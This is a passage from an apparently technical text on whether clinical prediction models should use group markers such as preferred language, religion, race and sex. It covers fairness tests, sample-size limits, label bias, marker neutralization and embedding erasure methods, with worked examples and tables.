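Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a test that compares models within each group. They start from the idea that people who share personal information with a model should get better predictions in return. Let *R*<sub>g</sub> be the average error among members of group g. The marker-blind model is *h*<sub>0</sub>, and *h*<sub>g</sub> is the marker-aware model when it receives the marker for group g. The use of a group attribute is fair if, for every group g and every other group g′:

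*R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g</sub>) ≤ *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>0</sub>)

*R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g</sub>) ≤ *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g′</sub>)

The top line, rationality, means that the group does at least as well with its own marker as with no marker. The bottom line, envy-freeness, means that it does at least as well with its own marker as with another group's. A model would violate envy-freeness if Tamil speakers could get more accurate predictions by telling the clerk that they preferred English.

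Checking rationality requires training only one extra model. Checking envy-freeness requires no further training, because the developer can rerun the marker-aware model on each patient's record with a different marker. The error can be the share of wrong classifications, or a measure of miscalibration if doctors act on the risk itself. The conditions assume that patients want accurate predictions, so they don't settle disputes about polar uses such as overbooking.

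The next table shows the error rates of a model that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The markers are age group and sex.

| Group | Patients | Error without markers | Error with markers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
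| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

Adding the marker lowered overall error by one percentage point but raised it for men under 30 and women over 60, who would have been better off with the marker-blind model. However, this amounted to only about three extra errors among the older women and one or two among the young men.

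These are also errors on the training data. In the team's main experiments with the same dataset, a model of this type that used the markers had an error rate of 34.2% on held-out patients, one percentage point higher than without them. A developer who looked only at the training data would have seen an improvement that didn't extend to new patients.

### How a useful marker can harm a group

When adding markers makes a model less accurate for one group, a common cause is that the model is too simple for the way the markers combine. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an invented example with 101 patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have the disease, while none of the 24 young women and 27 older men do. The marker-blind model predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. The marker-aware model can only add one amount to a patient's score for being young and another for being female.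 At best, it is right about the young men, older women and older men, but young women get both additions, so it wrongly predicts the disease in all 24 of them. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but the marker-blind model made no errors for young women.

Something similar could happen with language if patients who prefer another language have a higher risk when they live alone but a lower risk when they live with family. A model that adds a fixed amount for language will then help those who live alone and harm the others. A model can also fail by raising or lowering a group's baseline risk when it should change the weight of another input, as in the example of missing family histories among Spanish speakers.

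Choosing between models by their overall error can also leave one group no better off. In another invented example, a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. The marker-blind model makes 40 errors, 20 in each of groups A and B. The marker-aware model makes 25 errors with one test and 30 with the other, so a developer picks the version with 25. That version reduces group B's errors to 5 but leaves group A's at 20. The rejected version would have reduced group A's errors to 10 and left group B's at 20.

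Training a separate model for each group avoids some of these problems, but each model has fewer patients to learn from. Across six clinical datasets, Suriyakumar and colleagues found no method that prevented harm in all of them. They report that the most common type of model caused a statistically significant violation for at least one group in four of the six datasets. That count is hard to trust, because the table behind it lists six significant gains and four significant violations for only six groups in the sleep apnea data. The groups in these datasets were defined by age, sex and HIV status, not language or religion.

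### Race and sex in a kidney injury model

The same researchers tested a model that predicts death in intensive care among 2,066 patients with sudden kidney failure who needed continuous dialysis. The markers were race and sex.

| Group | Error with markers | Gain from markers |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | 3.5 |
| White women | 21.9% | 2.0 |
| Women of other races | 20.4% | 6.6 |
| Black men | 29.4% | −2.7 |
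| White men | 21.9% | 8.1 |
| Men of other races | 25.3% | −1.9 |
| All | 27.1% | 1.4 |

The markers improved predictions overall but made them worse for Black men and men of other races, so the model violated rationality for both groups. It also violated envy-freeness, because men of other races would have had a lower error rate if they had reported a different race.

For Black women, the model passed the rationality test with an error rate of 55.5%, which is worse than a coin toss. About half of all patients in the study died, so predictions with that error rate were useless to these women. Fair use compares a group's predictions with the available alternatives and doesn't require them to be good. A model trained only on Black women reportedly did 33 points better, but the test data contained only about 413 patients, of whom probably a few dozen at most were Black women.

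Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that the hospital could stop asking men for their race, because the gains for Black men and men of other races would outweigh the loss for White men. But their own table shows that White men would lose 8.1 points and the others would gain less than 3, so overall error among men would fall only if White men made up less than a quarter of the men. Their proposal to use the marker-blind model only for the groups that the markers harm is better.

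They conclude that a model should include race only when there is evidence of a gain, but that hospitals should keep collecting it to check how well models work for each group. The same reasoning applies to preferred language, which hospitals need to record anyway to arrange interpreters.

### Which way the test should point

A difference in error between two models could be due to chance, so the developer needs a statistical test. The direction of the test follows from the definition. A group's gain is its error without the marker minus its error with it:

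gain = *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>0</sub>) − *R*<sub>g</sub>(*h*<sub>g</sub>)

A negative gain violates rationality. To look for evidence of harm, a developer should start by assuming that the gain is at least zero and reject this assumption only if the data make it implausible.

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe this test correctly in words, but their formula has the opposite sign. In the formula, the null hypothesis is a gain of zero or less, so rejecting it is evidence that the marker helps. The conference version, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), has the same mistake. A developer who ran the test from the formula but interpreted the result from the wording would report every group that clearly benefited as harmed.

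Both tests are legitimate, but they place the burden of proof differently. The test for harm keeps the marker unless there is good evidence against it, while the test for benefit removes it unless there is good evidence in its favor. The choice matters most for small groups, where good evidence either way is unlikely. Suppose the 123 women over 60 in the sleep apnea table had been held-out patients, and the markers had changed only three of their classifications, all from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go that way one time in eight, so the result would be weak evidence of harm.

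Testing is harder still when there are many groups. Six groups require six rationality tests and 30 envy-freeness tests. The nearly thirty religion values in Utah would require about 30 and 870. At the usual 5% level, around 45 of those 900 tests would show a violation by chance even if the marker made no difference to anyone. Correcting for multiple testing prevents most of these false alarms but also makes real violations harder to detect.

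### When a group is too small to test

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, calculated how many attributes a model can use while still allowing anyone to verify that every group benefits. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves their average size. With data on 50,000 patients, a model can use at most three such attributes if we want to verify that every group gains at least one percentage point in accuracy. With 19 attributes, even data on all eight billion people would not be enough.

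These limits are the points beyond which, in the worst case, any test can be wrong at least half the time, which is no better than guessing. One of the calculated error rates is 97%, which is impossible for the measure they use, because it averages two kinds of error and a coin toss would get it down to 50%. Cornelis and colleagues derived a better formula that never exceeds 50%. For an average error rate of no more than 25%, which is still lenient, *k* yes-or-no attributes and a minimum gain of *ε* require the following number of patients in each group:

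*m* ≥ ln(1 + 2<sup>*k*</sup>) / ln(1 + *ε*<sup>2</sup>)

With one attribute and a gain of one point, each of the two groups needs about 11,000 patients. With two attributes, each of the four groups needs about 16,000, or 64,000 in total. By this stricter standard, 50,000 patients are enough for only one attribute.

Both calculations assume the worst case, in which the marker changes every patient's classification from right to wrong or the reverse. Most markers change far fewer classifications. If a marker changes one in ten, *ε*<sup>2</sup> in the formula becomes *ε*<sup>2</sup>/0.1, and the minimum for one attribute drops from 11,000 to about 1,100 patients per group. No test with fewer patients than this can be reliable in every situation, and a useful test needs more.

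Suppose one patient in forty belongs to a religious group, and adding the religion field changes the model's classification of one in ten of them. The table shows how many held-out patients a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true change in that group's error rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change in the group's error rate | Group members needed | Total patients needed |
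|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 310,000 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 78,000 |
| 5 points | 310 | 12,000 |

The Utah readmission study had 2,787 hospitalizations. A group that made up one in forty of them would have about 70, and the religion field would change the classification of about seven. If five changes were improvements and two were mistakes, the group's error rate would fall by about four percentage points, but a result at least that good would happen by chance 23% of the time, so the study couldn't show whether the field helped this group.

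Cornelis and colleagues found the same problem in much larger data. They added age group and race to a model that predicted which MIMIC-III patients would stay more than three days. The error rate fell by 0.3 percentage points across all 13,337 test patients but rose by 2.2 points, or about 15 patients, among the 696 who were non-White and aged 18 to 45. The researchers wanted to detect gains as small as 0.2 points but calculated that any test for such a gain could be wrong more than 40% of the time.

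The results looked different when the model predicted the length of stay itself. Predictions improved for every group, and most for young non-White patients. The test's calculated minimum error rate was also much lower, at under 5%. A yes-or-no classification discards information about how far off each prediction was. The developer of a readmission model should therefore compare predicted risks with outcomes, as well as count correct flags.

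Larger samples won't always be available, so a developer often has to decide without a conclusive test. In that case, it makes sense to require a plausible reason for the marker's effect and to report that the effect on the group is unknown. Dropping every marker without proven benefit would remove nearly all information about small groups, including important information such as whether a patient with severe anemia will refuse a transfusion. But if developers kept every marker that hasn't been proven harmful, they would let in dozens of meaningless codes.

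### Ranking inputs by the bias they cause

The tests so far require the developer to know which marker to examine. Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023), in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, propose a way to search all of a model's inputs. They reduce each input to two categories, swap its values in the test data, and measure how much the distribution of predictions changes. They then rank the inputs by the size of this change.

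Swapping one input by itself shows only its direct effect. If the method changed a patient's preferred language from Tamil to English, the record might still show an interpreter at every visit. A second version also changes the inputs that the swapped one influences. This is more realistic, but the developer must know which inputs influence which, and a mistake can change the ranking.

Openja and colleagues distinguish this ranking from ordinary importance, which is how much an input affects the model's predictions overall, without comparing groups. They argue that an input that causes a lot of bias but has little importance is a good candidate for removal, and that someone who knows the subject should decide.

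That last condition is essential because the method doesn't use the patients' outcomes. A field showing that a patient refuses transfusions might rank near the top because it changes the predictions a lot, even though those changes are correct. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, as in swap tests of language models, which would give the marker a low rank. The envy-freeness test makes a similar swap but compares the errors, so it can distinguish a useful change from a harmful one. The ranking is better suited to finding unexpected proxies, such as a billing code that stands in for language, which the developer can then test by ablation.

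### What every test misses when the labels are biased

Ablation and the fair use conditions compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so label bias can make a harmful marker look beneficial. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not work when labels are biased.

The delirium study shows how much the measured rate of a condition can depend on the label. In the MIMIC data, where the label came from billing codes, 8% of the test patients were labeled as having delirium, compared with 47% in St. Louis, where staff used a standard bedside assessment. The patients differed too, but much of the gap is probably delirium that nobody entered as a billing code. If staff missed delirium more often in patients they couldn't easily talk to, every fairness test based on billing codes would miss the same cases.

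The pain study has a similar weakness. High pain was less common in the records of patients who didn't speak English (52%) than in those of English speakers (61%). The patients who didn't speak English may have had less pain, or some of them may have been unable to describe it. A model that learned to predict less pain for them would pass the tests in either case.

A developer can test how wrong the labels would have to be to change the decision about a marker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, where the label was another arrest and the true outcome was another offense. They simulated the offenses under many assumed relationships between neighborhood and offending, and compared models with and without neighborhood as an input. The model without neighborhood was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to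 reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and the model with it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The simulation can't show which assumption is true, so someone still needs to find out how neighborhood relates to reoffending.

### A procedure for preferred language

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days, so nurses can phone them. The developer trains one model without preferred language and one with it coded as "English" or "another language", then tests both on 10,000 held-out discharges. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the other inputs contain no information about language.

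| | English | Spanish | Cantonese | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharges | 8,000 | 1,400 | 500 | 100 |
| Returned within 30 days | 18.0% | 24.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Average prediction, marker-blind | 18.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Average prediction, marker-aware | 18.0% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

If the developer compared only English speakers with everyone else, the marker-aware model would look perfectly calibrated, because 21.6% of the 2,000 patients in the second group returned, as the model predicted. A more careful developer would take these steps in order.

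1. **Write down the purpose and the decision rule before seeing any results.** Here a high score brings a phone call, so an estimate that is too low could cost a patient a call. The developer might decide to keep language if it improves calibration for at least one language group without clearly worsening it for another.

2. **Check the language field.** Staff should ask a sample of patients which language they prefer and compare the answers with the record. If the field is as inaccurate as it was in Toronto, the hospital should fix it before testing anything else.

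3. **Check the label.** Insurance claims or follow-up calls can show whether patients returned to a different hospital. If Cantonese speakers often go to one with Cantonese-speaking staff, and this hospital sees only 70% of their returns, their true rate is about 21%. The marker-aware prediction of 21.6% would then be nearly right, and the comparisons below would be misleading.

4. **Run the ablation and compare the results for each language.** If the labels are sound, the code helps Spanish speakers, whose predictions go from 5.3 points too low to 2.4 points too low. It harms Cantonese speakers, whose predictions go from 3.7 points too high to 6.6 points too high. Repeating the ablation on other random splits would show how stable these differences are.

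5. **Check the fair use conditions.** Cantonese speakers would get better predictions from the marker-blind model (18.7%), or by claiming to prefer English (18.0%), so the code violates both conditions for them. Their true return rate is probably between 12% and 18%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a prediction of 21.6%.

6. **Identify the groups that are too small to judge.** Of the 100 patients who preferred other languages, 20 returned, so their true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Both models' predictions are within that range, and the developer should report that the effect on these patients is unknown.

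7. **Fix the model and test it on new patients.** Separate codes for Spanish and Cantonese would probably solve the problem in step 5. The developer would be choosing them because of these 10,000 discharges, however, so the same discharges can't provide a fair test of whether they work.

8. **Compare net benefit at the risk level that triggers a call.** If the two models select almost the same patients in every language group, the hospital can leave language out and lose very little.

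9. **Repeat the tests at each hospital that will use the model, and whenever care changes.** If the calls work and the nurses make them in Spanish, fewer Spanish speakers will return. The weight that the model learned for language will then be too high, and the developer will have to account for the calls before retraining it, or the model may learn that these patients no longer need them.

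## Replacing, limiting or erasing a marker

When tests show that a marker helps one group and harms another, a hospital has options besides keeping or deleting it. A developer can measure what the marker stands for, use the marker in training but not in predictions, or block only some of its effects. Developers can also strip it out of text or let each patient decide whether to report it. Most of these options worsen calibration somewhat or need data that nobody has collected yet.

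### Measuring what the marker stands for

| Marker | Possible replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred language | Whether the patient needed an interpreter and got one | Staff may record the need only when they book someone |
| Religion | Whether the patient refuses transfusion or plans to fast | Somebody has to ask, and the answer can change |
| Ancestry | Result of a genetic test | Most patients have never had the test |

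A good replacement can also work in a new hospital where the marker fails. In the earlier example, one hospital has interpreters and the other doesn't. A model trained in the hospital without interpreters, using "needed an interpreter and didn't get one" as a predictor, would predict the right risk in both, because everyone who needs an interpreter in the other hospital gets one.

Old records rarely contain the information that would replace a marker, so a hospital may have to collect it for a year or more before a developer can train a model on it. Where a genetic test replaces ancestry, a model that treats "no result" as "no variant" will underestimate the risk of the one in 40 untested patients of Ashkenazi Jewish descent who carry a harmful BRCA variant, so ancestry stays useful until everyone has had the test.

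Replacing a marker doesn't necessarily protect privacy. A field for transfusion refusal predicts better than a religion field, but it identifies most Jehovah's Witnesses almost as clearly.

### Lung volumes without race

The most detailed test of replacing a marker concerns race. Doctors assess a patient's lungs by comparing how much air the patient can breathe out with how much a reference equation predicts for a healthy person. Older equations included race. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that could replace race, using data from 159,893 healthy adults in UK Biobank and NHANES, a US national health survey.

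They trained models on UK Biobank data, starting with age, sex and standing height, then adding sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status one at a time. At each step they also trained a version with race. The table shows the average error for Black participants, in liters. The errors for the models with race are calculated from the percentage reductions the team reported.

| Inputs so far | UK Biobank, without race | UK Biobank, with race | NHANES, without race | NHANES, with race |
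|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, height | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| + sitting height | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| + waist circumference | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| + immigration status | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

In UK Biobank, including race cut the error by 47% at the first step and by 25% at the last. The new inputs supplied some of the information that race had provided, but they barely improved the models that already included race. Even with all the new inputs, the error without race was 0.51 liters, about a sixth of the average Black participant's lung volume. Shah and colleagues suggest that genes and childhood exposures may account for some of the remaining error.

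Immigration status is a dubious replacement, although it looks like the best one in the British data. About 70% of the Black participants and 89% of the Asian participants were immigrants, compared with 4% of the White participants. By these figures, about half of the immigrants weren't White, compared with fewer than 2% of everyone else, so the model may have used the column mostly as a proxy for race. In NHANES, where 62% of Hispanic participants were immigrants, adding immigration status raised the error for Hispanic participants from 0.38 to 0.55 liters. Presumably the model had learned from the British data that immigrants have smaller lungs and applied this to people for whom it wasn't true.

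The NHANES results for sitting height also need some caution. The 2007–2008 survey didn't measure it, so the team estimated it from other measurements and race. The "race-blind" model therefore got some information about race for those participants.

The race-aware models were also less reliable for some new patients. UK Biobank has no Hispanic category, so the team coded Hispanic participants in NHANES as "Other", and adding race then increased the prediction error for these participants by 4% to 36%. A language field could fail in the same way if a new hospital's most common language was grouped under "other" in the training data. Shah and colleagues included language in their first analysis of factors associated with lung volume, but not in these models.

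### Training with the marker, predicting without it

Deleting a marker before training lets the model attribute its effect to correlated inputs. In an earlier example, an insurance plan was more common among higher-risk patients but did not affect anyone's health. A model trained without the marker predicted a higher risk for everyone on the plan, including the 80 people whose risk was only 10%.

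Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, propose training the model with the marker and then giving every patient the same marker value at prediction. This is easiest in an additive model, where each input contributes its own separate amount to the score. If the higher-risk group in the example is the one that prefers another language, a marker-aware model would learn:

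log-odds of the outcome = −2.20 + 0.81 × (prefers another language) + 0 × (on the plan)

Log-odds of −2.20 correspond to a risk of 10%, and −1.39 to 20%. When the model includes the marker, giving weight to the plan doesn't improve its predictions. The developer then sets the language term to zero for everybody. For the last column of the table, the developer also raises the baseline so that the average prediction matches the overall rate of 12%.

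| | Patients | True risk | Marker-blind | Language term set to zero | Zero, with baseline raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, not on plan | 720 | 10% | 10.5% | 10% | 12% |
| English, on plan | 80 | 10% | 16.7% | 10% | 12% |
| Other language, not on plan | 40 | 20% | 10.5% | 10% | 12% |
| Other language, on plan | 160 | 20% | 16.7% | 10% | 12% |

The 80 English speakers on the plan no longer get inflated scores. But predictions for patients who prefer another language are now 8 points too low, even with the raised baseline. The marker-blind model's predictions for them were only 4.6 points too low on average, because the plan acted as a proxy for the marker. Ghili and colleagues acknowledge that their method sacrifices calibration, as does any method that stops other variables from acting as proxies. Deleting the race term from the finished Pennsylvania heart disease equation caused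 a similar loss of calibration.

Giving every patient the same marker value is a poor choice if the difference in risk is real and the patient wants an accurate estimate, but a better one if the difference comes from biased labels. In the earlier example of a hospital where staff missed more cases among patients who preferred a language other than English, giving everyone the value for English produces a prediction of 18%, which is closer to the true risk of 20% than the marker-blind model's 16.8%. Giving everyone the value for "another language" would produce 12%. The developer therefore has to know which group's labels are more reliable before choosing the fixed value.

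Ghili and colleagues define fairness by two conditions. First, patients who differ only in the marker must get the same score. Second, within each group, the model must not reverse the best marker-aware model's ranking of any two patients, and it must give equal scores to patients whom that model ranks equally. The marker-blind model above breaks the second condition because it gives English speakers with equal risk different scores depending on their insurance. The researchers prove that if the marker enters through a separate term, the most accurate classifier that meets both conditions makes the same decisions as the neutralized model with a suitable cutoff.

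The proof doesn't cover models in which the marker changes the weight of another input. In the colorectal cancer model by Zink and colleagues, family history hardly predicted cancer for Black participants, but setting everyone's race to White would give their family history the same weight as that of White participants.

Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, suggest neutralizing race and ethnicity in models of pregnancy complications. They used records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the northwestern United States and a type of additive model with a separate risk curve for each input. A developer can inspect the curve for race and flatten it before deploying the model. Race was the second most important input for predicting stillbirth, so flattening its curve could change many predictions,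 but the team didn't report calibration afterwards. Their models could also include up to ten terms that combine two inputs, and flattening the main curve would leave any terms involving race in place.

### Who gets screened for lung cancer

A developer can also neutralize a marker in one part of a model and keep it in another. In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) tested this on a calculator that estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from CT screening for lung cancer. People qualify for screening at 16.2 days. The calculator combines the risk of dying of lung cancer with life expectancy, and both estimates use race and ethnicity.

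African Americans' risk of lung cancer death is 48% higher than that of White people with similar smoking histories and other risk factors, which increases the benefit of screening. But their risk of death from any cause is also 22% higher, which reduces the years of life that screening can add. Hispanic and Asian Americans have lower estimated risks of both.

Landy and colleagues compared removing race and ethnicity with a "counterfactual" rule. Under this rule, the calculator estimates a person's life expectancy twice, once with their own race or ethnicity and once as if they were White, and uses whichever gives the greater benefit. The table shows how the number of eligible people aged 50 to 80 would change.

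| Change to the calculator | African American | Hispanic American | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove race from both parts | −39% | +108% | +73% |
| Remove race from life expectancy only | +13% | −14% | −26% |
| Counterfactual life expectancy | +13% | No change | No change |
| Counterfactual life expectancy and cancer risk | No change | +94% | +72% |

Removing race from both parts would exclude about 414,000 African Americans, who would gain an average of 18.5 days from screening according to the original calculator. The Hispanic and Asian Americans who would become eligible would gain fewer than 14 days on average. The race-blind cancer model predicted only 72% of the lung cancer deaths that occurred among African Americans, although its AUROC was almost as high as before.

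Using the counterfactual life expectancy made about 138,000 more African Americans eligible and made nobody ineligible. They would gain an average of 15.5 days, slightly below the threshold, so using it means deliberately accepting a small overestimate of their benefit. An online version of the calculator now uses the counterfactual life expectancy. Applying the same substitution to cancer risk was a mistake for African Americans, because treating them as White lowers their predicted cancer risk and cancels the gain.

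The original calculator estimated all of these benefits, so the comparison assumes it is accurate for every group. The data used to check its cancer model contained 98 lung cancer deaths among African Americans, 31 among Hispanic Americans and only four among Asian Americans. The claim that nobody loses also depends on having enough scanners. If screening places were limited, each newly eligible person could displace someone with more to gain.

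The rule could plausibly work for language. If patients who prefer another language die earlier because they get worse care, a hospital might not want their shorter life expectancy to count against them. But the rule would be dangerous for a Jehovah's Witness who is considering surgery, because she would get an estimate for patients who accept transfusions, and her operation would be done without them.

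### Allowing some pathways and blocking others

Landy and colleagues in effect let race influence eligibility through cancer risk but not through a shorter life expectancy. Causal methods formalize this kind of decision. The developer draws a diagram of how group membership affects the other inputs and the prediction, marks each pathway as acceptable or not, and adjusts the model to cancel the effects of the unacceptable ones.

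*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) simplifies the task by classifying individual variables instead of whole pathways. Some are proxies, which should have no overall influence on the prediction. Others are "resolving" variables, which group membership may affect in a way the developer accepts. In a readmission model, a developer might treat an interpreter charge in the billing data as a proxy and kidney function as a resolving variable.

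A proxy such as an interpreter charge can still affect predictions through other inputs after it is deleted from a model. Suppose visits with an interpreter last 10 minutes longer, and a readmission model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk for each minute of a visit. Using an interpreter then raises the prediction by 2 points through visit length, even if the interpreter charge is not an input. To cancel this effect, the developer can include the charge with a weight of −2 points. Visits that run long for other reasons still raise the score.

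The calculation depends on the diagram being right. If interpreted visits were longer because those patients were sicker, the −2 would hide real illness. A full treatment would also require judging every path from the group to the prediction. The 2017 paper calls this "tedious in practice", and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) repeats the warning.

Which pathways are acceptable depends on what the model is used for, and no algorithm can work that out from the data. Suppose patients who prefer another language return to the hospital more often because nobody books interpreters for their follow-up visits. The model should count that pathway if a high score brings a phone call, since these patients need the call. But if a high score makes a rehabilitation unit less likely to accept them, counting the pathway would penalize them for the hospital's failure. In the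 screening study, the researchers chose which pathways were acceptable, but a hospital could ask clinicians, interpreters and patients from the affected groups to review the diagram, and publish what they decide.

An equation that seems to avoid such judgments can still contain them without anyone noticing. Lung specialists now recommend a reference equation that averages across racial groups. A lower "normal" for Black people could hide disease if their lower lung volumes reflect pollution and other harmful exposures, but a shared "normal" could label healthy people as ill if the gap reflects harmless differences in build. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, calculated where the averaged equation falls between these two explanations. Suppose the old equation predicted 3.0 liters for a Black patient and 3.5 for a White patient of the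 same age, sex and height, and the new one predicts 3.31 for both. The Black patient's predicted value has moved 0.31/0.5, or 62%, of the way to the White patient's old value. They found this same figure for Black adults in the United States, so the equation behaves as if exposures caused 62% of the gap, although nobody chose that number or showed that it is right.

This also complicates the results of Shah and colleagues. They measured their models' error against the volumes people actually have, which are not the same as the volumes those people would have had with cleaner air.

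### Erasing a marker from text

Clinical notes have no separate term for a patient's language that a developer could set to zero, so the simplest alternative is to delete words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, removed 33 judgmental terms, such as "noncompliant", "belligerent" and "refused", from the MIMIC-III notes used to train a model that predicts death in intensive care. The model improved overall. In a test using notes from the first 24 hours, the gap in F1 score between Black and White patients fell from 2.97% to 0.05%. The F1 score combines the share of deaths that the model predicted with the share of its death predictions that were correct.

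These words express a clinician's attitude and don't name a group, so the result is little evidence of what deleting "Russian" or "kosher" would do. Adam and colleagues found that a model can still infer race after the most telling words are deleted. Deleting words from a list can also remove clinical facts, as when deleting "refused" turns "refused transfusion" into "transfusion".

Other methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts text. In adversarial training, the developer trains one model to predict the clinical outcome and a second, the adversary, to predict the group from the first model's embeddings. The first model is penalized whenever the adversary is right, so it learns embeddings that make the group harder to predict. This doesn't guarantee that the group information is gone, because a newly trained adversary may still recover it. *Null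 It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which new classifiers of the same design as the adversary could often still extract the attribute.

In *Debias-CLR*, Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tried a different training method on heart failure patients' records. On their measure of ethnic bias, where 0 means none, the score went from 1 to 0.5 for diagnostic codes and from −1 to 0.3 for procedure reports, which is a smaller bias in the opposite direction.

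Ravfogel and colleagues' own method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, which predicts the group from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding.
2. Remove from every embedding the direction that the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none can beat guessing the most common group.

The erasure method was tested on embeddings of single words that lean male or female. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network, which can use more complicated patterns, still reached 85% after erasure.

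*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, that needs only one round. It rests on a proof that no linear model can predict the group better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average embedding is the same in every group. (Better here means a lower loss on any of the standard convex measures used in training.) The formula for a new embedding is:

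*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average embedding. *W* rescales the embeddings so they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the groups' averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

In one test, a model predicted people's professions from short biographies, and researchers compared how often it was right for women and for men in the same profession. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced that gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the final classifier on those embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also widened the gap to 0.158. A hospital that erases a marker and later retrains its model could likewise lose most of the benefit.

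Equal averages can also be the wrong goal. Suppose half of a hospital's patients prefer another language, and 80% of them have some disease, compared with 20% of English speakers. An embedding contains just two numbers, one for the disease (1 or 0) and one for language. After LEACE, the disease number becomes:

| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers English | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
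| Prefers another language | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The group averages match, as intended, but a sick patient who prefers another language now looks less sick than an English speaker with the same disease. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can also infer the patient's preferred language.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the marker and the diagnosis are associated. In that case, no linear method can hide the marker both overall and within each diagnosis while leaving a linear signal of the diagnosis. Their version of LEACE equalizes the averages within each diagnosis rather than overall, which would give both groups in the table the same disease number. On chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the marker, it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost. The proof also applies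 to embeddings of notes, but the team tested only images.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | The listed words are gone | Every other clue |
| Adversarial training | The adversary used in training does badly | Whatever a new adversary can find |
| INLP | Linear classifiers do no better than guessing on the training data, if it runs to the end | Nonlinear patterns |
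| LEACE | No linear model beats a constant guess on the data used to fit it | Nonlinear patterns, and differences within a diagnosis |

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes preventing nonlinear models from recovering an erased marker as "largely an open problem". Its method tries to make the full distribution of embeddings, not just the average, the same for each group, and the developer chooses how much other information to lose.

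None of these studies erased language or religion. The methods should in principle work on either, but they can't separate harmful uses of a marker from necessary ones. Erasing religion from the notes of a severely anemic Jehovah's Witness would probably weaken the evidence that she refuses blood.

### Letting patients choose

*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets patients decide whether to report a marker. It is designed so that patients who report nothing get predictions at least as good, on average for their group, as those of a marker-blind model, while those who report a marker should get better ones. The system shows patients the expected gain before it requests a marker, and it doesn't request one from groups with no reliable gain.

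Joren and colleagues use a version of the earlier invented example with 101 patients and the age groups swapped. A marker-aware model reduces errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 are on older women, for whom the marker-blind model makes no errors. If older women can decline to report their group, there are no errors for any patient.

To build the system, the developer trains a pool of models with different combinations of markers, including separate models for each group. The developer then matches each possible answer with the model that works best for the people who could give it, tests every question on further patients, and drops questions without clear evidence of a benefit. In one model of deaths in intensive care, patients with HIV who were 30 or older could cut their error rate by an estimated 21.5 percentage points by also reporting their age. Younger patients with HIV would gain nothing,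 so the system didn't ask them.

The table shows error rates on held-out patients in six clinical datasets. The markers were age and sex in the first five datasets, plus race in the two cardiac ones, and HIV status and age in the last.

| Dataset | Everyone reports | Choice of two models | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% |
| Cardiac intensive care (eICU) | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% |
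| Cardiac intensive care (MIMIC) | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% |
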